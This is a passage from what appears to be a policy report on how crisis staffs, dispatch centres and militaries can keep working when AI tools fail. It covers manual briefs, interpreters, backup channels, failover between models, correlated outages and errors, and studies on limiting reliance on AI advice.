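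The offline kit holds what people would otherwise look up through the tool: the latest brief, maps, phone numbers, message templates and a glossary. Hospitals keep printed forms for when their electronic records are down, and a crisis staff can do the same. Printed copies are best, and a laptop that opens without a network login is the second choice. The kit should also include the organisation's own prompts and workflows, since the Pentagon found that some of these were stored in the system it was changing. Somebody has to be responsible for the kit and replace its contents on a fixed schedule, because a list of phone numbers can go out of date within months.

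People will be most tempted to skip the staged return, in which staff keep working by hand after the tool comes back and compare their work with the tool's. This takes extra work, so it should wait until the urgent decision is over. It also takes more comparisons than most people would guess. Suppose the repaired tool still makes a serious error in one brief out of 20. Ten briefs in a row would still have a 60% chance of looking fine, and it would take 59 clean briefs to bring that chance below 5%. A few good answers on the first morning are therefore weak evidence that the fault has gone. If the vendor or the government has withdrawn the tool for good, its replacement should go through the same trial.

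### Writing a brief by hand

Militaries kept teaching the compass and paper map after GPS arrived, and Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, sees the same precaution emerging for AI. The precedent is helpful but inexact. A map does nearly everything GPS does for a soldier on foot, only more slowly, whereas nothing in the offline kit can process 300 intelligence reports. The manual brief therefore has to cover less, and the staff should agree on its format before they need it.

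One page is enough for most urgent decisions. It starts with the decision, the person who must make it and the latest time it can take effect. It then lists separately what the staff know, what they assume and what they don't know. It ends with the options, the main risk of each and the time of the next update.

The most important step is to separate what staff know, what they assume and what they don't know. In a flood evacuation, for example, the staff *know* that the river at the north bridge stood at 4.1 metres at 16:10, because a gauge measured it. They *assume* the bridge will stay open until 18:00, because last year it closed at 4.5 metres. They *don't know* whether the south road is passable, and a patrol will report on it at 16:45. A fluent summary might include only the claim that the north bridge will stay open until 18:00. The commander would not know that this claim is based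 on last year's closing level and a guess about how fast the river is rising.

Each known fact on the page carries the number of its entry in a source log, which records when the item arrived, who sent it, what it claims and whether anything else confirms it. An AI answer should never count as a source. The entry has to be the document behind the answer, and if nobody can find one, the claim comes off the page. If West Midlands Police had followed that rule, the officer who wrote about the West Ham match would have had to look for a record of it.

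A staff with 30 minutes might divide the time like this:

- **5 minutes:** agree on the decision and the two or three facts that would change it.
- **15 minutes:** share out the reports, starting with those that bear on these facts, and log them.
- **8 minutes:** one person writes the page.
- **2 minutes:** someone else checks every name, number and time against the log.

The check may seem very short, but it allows 12 seconds for each detail on a page with ten of them, which is enough if the entry numbers are there. Skipping some of the material saves time. What to skip depends on the situation, so whoever has followed events most closely should decide.

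Another useful technique comes from the Fort Polk exercise, where the lead planner talked through the whole operation at a map for about 20 minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Thirty minutes later, the AI had turned the transcript into a draft order. If the tool fails, the staff can still hold the talk and have two note-takers write straight into the template. Because the planner had built the concept by hand, the brigade would have lost only the help with typing and formatting. A staff that had also asked the AI for the concept would have a harder time recovering.

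### Translating without the tool

Duty officers can practise writing briefs, but staff who don't speak a language such as Vietnamese can't learn it during an outage. Manual fallback for translation therefore mostly means knowing who speaks the language and being able to reach them quickly.

The interpreter roster is therefore the centre of the plan. It should list at least two names for each likely language, with phone numbers, hours, security clearances and the time each person took to join the last test call. Joining time matters more than the length of the list, since an interpreter who joins late may miss an emergency call altogether. The organisation may also have to pay interpreters to stay available. If a translation tool takes over the routine jobs they relied on for income, some will find other work, and the roster may have too few people when it is needed.

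Pre-translated messages cover the gap before an interpreter joins. A qualified translator prepares them when there is no emergency, and a second speaker of the language checks them. A weather office would use them for the few warnings that tell people to take shelter, with blanks for the place and time. A dispatcher would use recorded questions that a caller can answer with yes, no or a number, such as "Is the person breathing?" The messages work in only one direction and don't help the dispatcher understand a long reply, so the questions have to keep the answers short.

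Speakers can also make the interpreter's job easier by putting one idea in each sentence, avoiding idioms, and stopping after every sentence or two. "Do not enter the harbour before 18:00" is safer than "We'd rather you held off on the harbour for the time being", which an interpreter could reasonably turn into a suggestion.

Read-back catches many of the remaining errors. The listener repeats the important details, the interpreter translates them back, and the speaker confirms or corrects them. Pilots do much the same when they repeat a controller's instruction. Read-back works best for numbers, times, places and the word "not". It is weaker on tone and ambiguous terms, because an interpreter who has misunderstood a word may make the same mistake in both directions. Asking the other side what they will do next is a better way to test whether they understood tone and ambiguous terms.

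### Keeping messages moving

When a communication tool fails, staff need to know which part they have lost. If only the AI that drafts messages has stopped, email or radio still works and people can write the messages themselves. If the channel is down, they need another one and can use a PACE plan to find it.

PACE stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The U.S. Senate bill defines it as a framework for ensuring continuity of operations when primary systems become unavailable. In practice it is a ranked list of four ways to get a message through. A county emergency centre might use its AI-assisted messaging platform first, an ordinary phone call second, radio third, and a messenger in a car last. Both offices need the same list, because a radio call will go unanswered if the other office is waiting by the phone.

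The list also needs a time limit for each channel, which planners can easily forget. If staff spend five minutes on each of the first three channels, they reach the messenger after 15 minutes, which leaves only five minutes of a 20-minute window for the drive. With a limit of two minutes each, they would reach the messenger after six minutes and have 14 left. For very urgent messages, it is better to use two channels at once, even though some people will get the same message twice.

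Staff use message templates in place of the AI's drafting. The messages are dull, but that doesn't matter in an emergency. A public warning needs to include who is sending it, what has happened, where, what people should do, by when, and when they will hear more. Staff fill in the blanks, and a second person reads the result aloud before it goes out.

Finally, someone keeps a paper log of every message with the time, the sender, the recipient, the exact words and whether the recipient acknowledged it. The log stops a new shift from repeating or contradicting an earlier instruction. It also lets staff update the electronic record afterwards, so that the tool's summaries include what happened while it was unavailable.

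### Forty minutes before a call

Suppose a government crisis cell is handling a collision between one of the government's patrol boats and another country's fishing vessel. The minister will speak to a foreign counterpart at 15:00. All day the cell has used an AI tool to translate the other side's written messages, and it planned to use the same tool to interpret the call. At 14:20 the tool stops responding.

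| Time | What the cell does |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | Tries the tool three times and gets an error each time |
| 14:23 | The duty lead declares the tool failed and hands out tasks from the printed plan |
| 14:25 | One person starts calling the interpreter roster; two others begin cutting the minister's talking points |
| 14:31 | The first interpreter has not answered; the second agrees to join by phone at 14:45 |
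| 14:45 | The interpreter joins, reads the script and rereads the counterpart's last message in the original |
| 14:55 | The minister, the interpreter and the note-taker are ready and test the line |
| 15:00 | The call begins |

The cell took three minutes to notice, two to switch and 30 to prepare, a total of 35 of the 40 minutes it had. If the duty lead had needed a director's approval, and finding the director had taken ten minutes, the total would have been 45 and the minister would have started the call unprepared.

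The minister has to cut talking points because an interpreter who waits for each speaker to finish roughly doubles the time everything takes. The minister had 12 points of about a minute each. With interpretation they would take 24 minutes, and the call lasts only 20. Four points take eight minutes and leave 12 for answers and read-back. The cell leaves complaints about who caused the accident for later and keeps the points that prevent another collision: "Our boat has stopped. It will stay five nautical miles from your vessel until 18:00. We ask your vessel to stay where it is. Do you agree?" The fourth point is a request for a second call at 17:30.

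Rereading the last message takes a few minutes and may be the most valuable part of the preparation. Until then, everything the cell believes about the other side's position has come through the tool. If the tool has turned a request for an explanation into a threat, nobody in the room will know. The interpreter can't recheck the whole day's messages in ten minutes, so the cell has to choose the one that matters most to the minister's decision.

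The plan also needs a deadline for finding an interpreter. If nobody on the roster has agreed to join by 14:40, the duty lead can ask the other side to provide one, but the cell will not be able to check that person's work. If the minister and the counterpart share a third language, they could use it for times and positions, but would be wise to leave anything delicate for later. Otherwise the cell sends a message that a translator prepared months earlier: "We have a technical problem. We will call you at 15:30. Our vessels will not move closer before then." The duty lead must first confirm with the navy that the last sentence is true.

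## The case for backup tools, and whether they fail together

The crisis cell had 40 minutes, and its interpreter joined after 25. A 911 dispatcher can't wait that long if the translation tool stops while a caller is trying to explain that a child isn't breathing. Recorded yes-or-no questions would help, but only a second translation tool could take over the whole conversation within seconds. People who hold the second position argue from cases like this that another tool is the realistic fallback where no human team can match the first one's speed or volume. The weather service's software translated several hundred alerts a day, and few agencies could afford to keep enough translators on shift to take over if it stopped.

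A backup tool also avoids the problem that people forget how to do the work manually. A model left unused for a year works as well as it did when it was installed.

Emil Michael is the best-known supporter of this position. In September he told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of its dispute with Anthropic, according to Vincent. His main reason was that the leading model changes every month or so, and a department with only one could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. This is an argument for choice more than for continuity, but clearing several models provides both. When the dispute began, Claude was still the only model authorised for classified work, Ma reports, so staff had no approved model to switch to.

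Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly advises companies to prepare for AI outages with several models, fallback workflows and continuity plans, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

### How failover works

Failover begins with a *health check*, a small automatic request that tests whether the tool still works. For example, a program might send "Where are you?" to a dispatch centre's translation tool every 30 seconds and compare the Spanish output with a stored translation. The centre needs its own check because vendors can be slow to announce failures. OpenAI told WIRED that a fault on 3 September 2026 began at about 7:43 am Pacific Time, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that the company's status page did not log the incident until 7:58.

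The program then needs a *threshold* for deciding that the tool has failed, because even a working tool misses a request now and then. Suppose one request in 100 fails by chance. A program that checks every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day, so if it switched after a single failure, it would do so needlessly about 29 times a day. Waiting for three failures in a row would reduce that to about once a year, but it would also delay the switch by 60 to 90 seconds when the tool really fails. That delay is fine for a staff writing a brief but too long for the dispatcher, who should also have a button to switch by hand.

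The next step is the *switch*, when the program starts sending requests to the backup. The backup has none of the conversation or documents that the main tool was working from, so the program has to send them again, which it can do only if the organisation has kept its own copy. Microsoft suggests telling users about the change when the stakes are high, and lists several ways a handover can go wrong. For example, the switch may come too late to help, or users may not know what to do once they have taken over.

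The backup will often do less than the main tool. A dispatch centre's second tool might translate text but not speech, and staff need to know this before a call. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that if an automated summary fails, users get ordinary keyword search and a short notice that summaries are offline.

The last step is to return to the main tool. The program should wait until the main tool has passed its checks for, say, 30 minutes, then switch back when no call is in progress. Otherwise, a tool that keeps recovering and failing will force users to switch back and forth. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page recorded a second period of errors after the company fixed its fault on 3 September.

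If all of this works, noticing and switching take less than two minutes, compared with five in the crisis cell's example. But a health check mainly detects outages. A fault that makes one answer in 100 wrong will almost never trigger a rule that requires three failures in a row, and a tool can translate "Where are you?" perfectly while getting the caller's street wrong. Thoughtworks similarly notes that ordinary monitoring software tracks whether a service is up and how fast it responds but often misses a decline in the quality of its answers.

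### What to keep in reserve

| Backup | When it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Second provider's model** | The main vendor has an outage or ends access | Both vendors may depend on the same data centre or network |
| **Same model from another host** | The vendor's own servers or website fail | It repeats the model's errors and may disappear in a withdrawal |
| **Smaller model on local hardware** | The internet or every outside vendor is unavailable | Its answers are usually worse |
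| **Stored outputs** | Staff need something the tool has already produced | They go out of date |
| **Plain search** | Staff need to find a document quickly | Somebody still has to read it |

A second way to reach the same model can be the cheapest backup. On 18 November 2025, a networking supplier's faulty configuration cut some users off from ChatGPT's website for about three hours. The mobile apps kept working, as did the connection that other companies' software uses, according to OpenAI (2025). A staff member with the app on an approved phone could have carried on working. A second route would not have helped users of the two models that Anthropic disabled for every customer on 12 June 2026.

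Local models have become more practical. Notebookcheck reports that a language model can now run on an iPhone, and that Meta's free Muse Glimmer needs a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. It acknowledges that neither matches the large cloud models. The difference may not matter much for a flood warning based on a template, but it would matter more for a summary of 300 intelligence reports, because a weaker model is more likely to leave out the important one.

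Stored outputs, such as the last complete brief, the day's translations and answers to common questions, are easy to overlook because they don't look like a tool. A study of automated traders gives some indirect evidence of their value. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a registry of AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where programs compete for small trading profits. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, but the programs they had already released kept trading as usual. Similarly, an evacuation order translated and saved before an outage would still be usable during it.

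Wu's result is less encouraging about second providers. These traders were technically skilled, had money at stake and could choose among many AI vendors, yet new releases fell by a third. Wu could not see which traders used AI or whether any switched, so some may have had good backups. But the fall suggests that a rival model on the open market is a poor fallback for someone who hasn't prepared to use it.

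Plain search works well when staff know what they are looking for. A search for "north bridge" brings up the gauge reading of 4.1 metres within seconds, but it misses a report that refers to "the crossing by the mill". Staff therefore need a list of alternative names and spellings, and the offline kit is a useful place to keep it.

### Why a second model needs its own tests

An organisation can sign up for a second model in minutes, but its existing workflows may not work with it. Staff may have spent months adjusting their prompts to the first model, and the second may respond to the same request for a short brief with four pages. Output formats may also differ. If dispatch software expects an address on its own line and the backup model puts it in the middle of a sentence, the address may not appear on the map.

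Language coverage also varies. A model that is good at Spanish may be poor at Haitian Creole, and the organisation needs to know that before somebody calls. Switching models can also lose specialist vocabulary. Lilt worked with forecasters on translating weather terms, and a general model brought in overnight would not have benefited from that work. A backup may also refuse requests that the main tool accepts, which could be a problem for military staff or police who have to write about violence. Finally, a classified network needs an approved model, and approval can take months, as the Pentagon's change of supplier showed.

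Thoughtworks advises keeping a set of tests for every model the organisation might use, and warns that failover between models adds cost and complexity. It suggests using another host for the same model as one way to avoid retesting.

Suppose every new version has to pass the same 59-brief trial as a repaired tool. If an organisation keeps three models and each vendor releases a new version every two months, it would run 18 trials a year, or 1,062 briefs. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 177 hours, more than four working weeks. Software can do part of this, such as confirming that the address is on the right line, and the organisation could test less often if its vendors let it stay on an old version. Michael's remark that the leading model changes every month is a reason to keep several models, but such frequent changes also add to the testing.

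### How often the tools fail

Published measurements of outages in 2026 count different things, so the figures vary a lot.

Ookla is the company behind Downdetector, a site where users report faults. It analysed 471 days of American reports and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number. The count for four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

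The increase is probably real but smaller than it looks. Ookla compared each service with its own median, and a service that grows quickly has many more users to complain at the end of the period than in the middle. The count is also a poor guide to how long each fault lasted.

Vendors' own figures show less disruption. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that the connection through which other software uses Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which meant roughly 20 hours of disruption. That figure had risen to 99.5% by early September, when Notebookcheck collected the vendors' latest numbers. ChatGPT's availability was 99.64%, or just under eight hours of downtime in 90 days, and OpenAI's connection for other software was available 99.94% of the time, or about 78 minutes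 of downtime. These are averages over all customers, so somebody who depends on one model could have had much more downtime.

Wu's registry covers a longer period. It lists 709 disruptions of one to 24 hours at 17 AI vendors from January 2025 to mid-October 2026, totalling 2,586.5 hours. That is about 1% of the time for the average vendor, though vendors may differ widely and some disruptions affected only part of a service. The count also excludes disruptions shorter than an hour. A trader may not care about a 40-minute outage, but it would have used up all the time the crisis cell had.

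One percent is therefore a fair round number for planning, and perhaps somewhat pessimistic for the best services.

### The common-cause sum

Suppose the main tool and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 1% of 1% of the time. That is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year, which almost any organisation could tolerate.

Now suppose that a tenth of each tool's failures have a shared cause, such as a data centre that both vendors rent. The shared failures take both tools down 0.1% of the time. Each tool also fails on its own 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures sometimes coincide:

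time both are down = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

That is about 11 times as much as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Time both tools are down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours |

Staff need the backup only when the main tool has failed, so the more useful number for them is the chance that the backup is also down at that moment. That chance is 1 in 100 if the two tools fail independently, but about 1 in 9 if a tenth of the failures are shared.

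The calculation also shows that money is better spent on reducing shared failures than on adding a third tool that depends on the same data centre. The third tool would reduce the 9.5 hours only to about 8.8, because a shared failure would take down all three. Cutting the shared portion of each tool's downtime from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the 9.5 hours to 1.7 with just two tools.

Nobody outside the vendors knows what share of failures affect a main tool and its backup together. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services. This is worrying for anyone who relies on failover, because AI companies often rent infrastructure from the same few suppliers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into infrastructure failures,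 badly configured models, faults in the software that runs the models, and operational failures. The last three types are less likely to affect several vendors at once. For example, if one vendor configures its model badly, a rival's model should be unaffected.

The organisation can also create a common cause of failure itself. Two tools from unrelated vendors will both be unreachable if staff log in to them through the same system and it fails, or if the office's only internet connection goes down.

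### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026, services from three of the largest AI companies failed within about 80 minutes of one another. The main times come from WIRED, ITPro and Xinhua.

| Pacific Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:23 am | Anthropic reports errors in several of its Claude models |
| 6:30 am | Grok, the model made by xAI, goes down on all its platforms |
| 7:43 am | OpenAI's fault begins, and some users lose ChatGPT and its coding tool |
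| 8:17 am | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 9:16 am | Anthropic marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 am | xAI marks its incident as resolved |

ITPro reports that OpenAI closed its incident at 9:15, while Notebookcheck reports 9:55. The second period of errors might explain the difference.

Staff who lost Claude at 6:23 and switched to ChatGPT would have had 80 minutes of normal service before losing their backup, while those who switched to Grok would have had seven minutes. Google's Gemini was the safest choice that morning. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) noted that day that some users had complained about Gemini but Google had not reported an official outage. Even Gemini may have been hard to adopt at short notice. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* said that Google's status page listed a problem with newly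 created access keys for its developer service. Customers who already had keys were better placed than anyone trying to sign up during the outage.

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, went down too, and its maker blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. So a product that offers several models can still fail when only some of them do.

SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, gave the clearest explanation. It said that Grok's problems followed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because, ITPro reports, it had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic's first alert came seven minutes before Grok's, which is consistent with both companies noticing the same event. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue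 but did not say whose infrastructure, and it declined to comment to WIRED. The two outages probably shared a cause, but neither company has confirmed this.

OpenAI's spokesperson instead blamed a routing error, and the company did not mention an outside supplier. Some reports pointed to a failure at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Azure's official history. Amazon, Google and the network company Cloudflare reported no failures that could explain the outages either.

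Some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but the number of outage reports makes this less likely. In the United States, ChatGPT's outage peaked at more than 35,000 reports on Downdetector, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. If reports roughly follow the number of people affected, ChatGPT had about 13 times as many users as the other two combined, so even if all of those users had moved, they would have added less than a tenth to its load. The domino effect is still a guess, but it can't be ruled out, because businesses that switch automatically could have moved a lot of traffic without filing reports, and a modest surge could have exposed a hidden fault in the routing.

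Overload is a bigger danger when the largest service fails first. The AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity because of a surge in requests on a day in June 2024 when ChatGPT had gone down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). A small provider that is an excellent backup on an ordinary day may be a poor one when millions of ChatGPT users also switch to it. An organisation that needs its backup during such an outage should ask the vendor for guaranteed capacity.

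A rough calculation can help show whether the overlap on 3 September was more than bad luck. Over the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was down 0.36% of the time and Claude's website 0.6%. If those failures were independent, the expected overlap for the whole period would be about three minutes. On 3 September alone, OpenAI's first fault lasted 34 minutes, all of them during Claude's outage, which is about 12 times the overlap expected for the full 90 days.

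The comparison is less damning than it sounds, since neither service was down for everyone and this single event attracted attention because it was unusual. An overlap of that length would happen by chance about once every three years for this pair of services, and more often across all the pairs of services people use. The overlap is a good reason to doubt that outages are independent, but it can't show how many are shared.

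### When both models make the same mistake

A second model could also check the first. A staff might give both models the same reports and trust whatever they agree on. This would catch the errors that a health check misses, but only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models and two large public sets of multiple-choice answers. It compared models in pairs, looking only at questions both had got wrong. In the first set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. They actually agreed 60% of the time. In the second set, which had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

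Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for an organisation that pairs the two best models on the market. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

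Suppose the main tool gets 100 facts wrong, and the second model also gets 50 of them wrong. (The 50 is invented, since the real number depends on the models and the work.) If the models chose among three wrong answers at random, they would agree on about 17 of those 50. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they would agree on 30, so the staff would see 30 false claims that both tools appeared to support. The other 70 errors would show up as disagreements, so the second model still helps. But a disagreement doesn't show which tool is right, so somebody has to find time to check.

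A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

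Both results come from multiple-choice tests, which probably exaggerate the problem, because a test often includes one tempting wrong answer, while a model that writes freely has many more ways to be wrong. Two models asked about Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in Britain might have invented different opponents, and the contradiction could have alerted the officer. Omissions are more worrying, because both models may leave out a report that is long, dull and badly written, and then there is no contradiction to notice.

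### Making the backup more independent

Supporters of backup tools can accept most of this and reply that organisations should choose backups that share fewer causes of failure with the main tool. Dai recommends mapping each tool's dependencies, including the infrastructure the AI vendor relies on. The list would cover the data centre, cloud company, network supplier, login system and underlying model. Any dependency listed for both the main tool and its backup could make them fail together.

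The columns are hard to fill in. Notebookcheck considers it nearly impossible for outsiders to tell where two providers share a dependency, and the vendors' brief explanations on 3 September support that view. The Pentagon can demand the information before it signs a contract, but a county dispatch centre probably can't. Even a vendor that answers may change its suppliers a month later.

A local model avoids much of this uncertainty, because staff can unplug the network cable and see whether it still works. It doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the main tool is down 1% of the time and the local model 5%, because the laptop is being repaired or the person who knows how to start the model is unavailable. If their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.05% of the time. That is less than half as often as two cloud tools that are each down 1% of the time but share a tenth of their failures.

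Both models could still fail at the same time. A power cut could disconnect the office from the main model and also stop the local one, unless the laptop has a charged battery. If both models read the same database, neither will be much use when the database is down. Somebody also has to be responsible for the machine, update the model and repeat the tests, and in a small agency that person may already have many other duties.

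A small local model from a different developer would probably share fewer errors with the main tool, since Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped most among accurate models of similar size. But it would also make more errors, so it would raise more false alarms as a check and write worse briefs as a replacement. It is better suited to tasks where mistakes are easy to see, such as filling in a message template that a second person reads aloud.

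For checking an important fact, staff should go to the original document before they ask another model.

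## The case for resting less on the tool

Practised staff and backup tools help only after somebody notices that the main tool has failed, as nobody did with the invented football match in Birmingham. People who hold the third position want to limit the damage from unnoticed failures too. They argue that a failure is safest when little depends on the tool, so an organisation should decide beforehand where, when and for what its staff may use it.

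Suppose a crisis staff gives its tool 100 tasks a day, one answer in 100 contains a serious error that nobody catches, and ten of the tasks feed decisions that nobody can reverse. The staff will act on about one bad answer a day, and about once every ten days that answer will shape an irreversible decision. If people did those ten tasks themselves, the staff would give up a tenth of the tool's help and avoid all of the tool's errors in irreversible decisions. People would make some mistakes of their own, though. The argument also weakens if people can't do those ten tasks fast enough by hand, which critics of restraint think is often the case.

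### Setting limits beforehand

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support tool. Commanders would also prepare their forces to change the tool's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Operators would need thorough training in the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record the tool's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents.

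CSET also warns that a tool that seems easy to use can lead an organisation to make hasty decisions, especially in extreme situations, when tolerance for risk is high. This is a reason for commanders to decide before a crisis how far to trust the tool.

CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which good models and data are lacking. By that standard, a staff might let a tool estimate when a river will peak but not whether a foreign government will back down. The distinction is useful, but a tool can still get physical predictions wrong. The AI at Fort Polk got travel times wrong by up to an hour, even though travel time is among the most physical things a staff estimates.

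The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no limits of this kind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such tools preserve human judgement because a person still makes the decision. That person, they say, may have no time to verify the recommendation. Some scholars of decisions to go to war also want safeguards in place before these tools are used in a crisis that leaves little time, including training and a habit of challenging the tool's output.

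A civilian agency could settle most cases with three questions. Can someone check the answer before the decision window closes? Can the agency reverse the decision? Who gets hurt if the answer is wrong? A county emergency centre might end up with rules like these:

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Finding a stored document | Use the tool freely, then open the document |
| Summarising the day's reports | Use it for background; no decision may rest on the summary alone |
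| Drafting a public warning | Use it to fill in an approved template; a second person reads the result |
| Translating an emergency call | Use it until an interpreter joins |
| Choosing which district to evacuate first | Don't use it |

Within the permitted tasks, the way people use the tool also affects how much depends on it.

### Judging before looking

One way to rely less on the tool is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. An intelligence officer might spend two minutes writing down the main threat before opening the AI summary. If the tool then stops, the staff already has something to work from, and if the two answers differ, the officer has a warning that one of them is wrong. The drawback is that people do part of the work twice.

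In an early trial, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs are examples of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept an answer.

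The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is a rough estimate from the published rates.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions | If the AI were wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | 42% | about 44% |
| **Advice shown immediately** | 8% | 56% | about 40% |
| **Cognitive forcing** | 27% | 57% | about 47% |

Cognitive forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. It helped on the questions the AI got wrong, where it recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the advice. If the AI had slowly degraded until half its answers were wrong, people who saw its advice immediately would have done slightly worse than people with no AI. That estimate assumes they would not have grown more suspicious as the errors mounted, though they might well have.

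The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from judging first, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so busy staff may not adopt them willingly.

A newer study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They got 93.17% right, which was better than they did without advice but not significantly better than when they saw the advice immediately. Answering first can't expose errors that the person and the AI share, which occurred in about 2% of cases.

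The method also failed outright in a trial with 373 participants that *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites, where three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Time pressure makes it harder to choose when to show the AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments that varied how long people had to decide. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those in a hurry found it harder to move away from a wrong prediction. In the other, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those in a hurry were more likely to keep their first answer. People in a hurry seem to stay with whichever answer came first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2023), people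 under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, with about the same accuracy.

None of these three experiments used experts, and expertise probably matters a great deal. If hurried people stick with their first view, that view is worth protecting when it belongs to a duty officer who has followed events all evening, but a newcomer's first guess may be worse than the tool's.

### Advice only on request

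A tool can also give advice only when someone asks for it. People then do more of the work themselves, so they lose less when the tool stops working, and they don't see a wrong answer before they have begun to think. *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* (Nair, Gressel and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised study in which people who received advice only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to follow misleading advice than people who received it unasked.

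Kokje and colleagues also tested this with 80 participants, who asked for the AI's answer on only 27% of the face pairs. An outage would not have affected their answers on the rest. But they were no more accurate overall than when the advice appeared automatically, because not asking helped them avoid some of the AI's errors but also made them miss some of its correct answers.

When they did ask, they were more likely to follow the advice. This makes sense, because people usually ask when they are stuck. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the same habit in Kenyan clinics, where clinicians consulted an AI tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases. People are least able to recognise a bad answer in such cases. An organisation that chooses advice on request should therefore require staff to check the tool's answers against an original document.

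AI advice can also hide uncertainty even when people have to ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect both for advice people requested and for advice that appeared automatically. People asked for much less advice when money depended on their answers, so high stakes may encourage some restraint. Still, staff whose brief includes a list of unknowns should write that list before anyone consults the tool.

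Offering AI help only on request won't limit its use by people who request it constantly. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students, some of whom could request AI help whenever they wanted. It warns that students without enough self-discipline may come to rely on such help and learn less.

There is also some evidence for making people consult the AI. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment by a behavioural research company on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In one scenario, participants had booked a meeting room and then learned of a better one that was free. Without AI, people who had paid a large non-refundable fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the worse room than people who had paid a small non-refundable deposit. Among participants who had to consult an AI before answering,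 the gap fell to 16 points. Giving participants a button to consult the AI if they wished did not reduce the gap significantly.

People who don't realise they are making a mistake have no reason to ask for help, so advice on request will miss many such mistakes. But BIT's result is less certain than it looks. Only 70% of the people who had to consult the AI finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who had no AI, so the two groups may have differed by the end. The AI also made another bias worse, by steering people towards a magazine subscription that the researchers had made look attractive with a decoy. The typical participant took almost ten minutes when they had to consult the AI, compared with six without it, a difference that a staff with a 20-minute window would notice.

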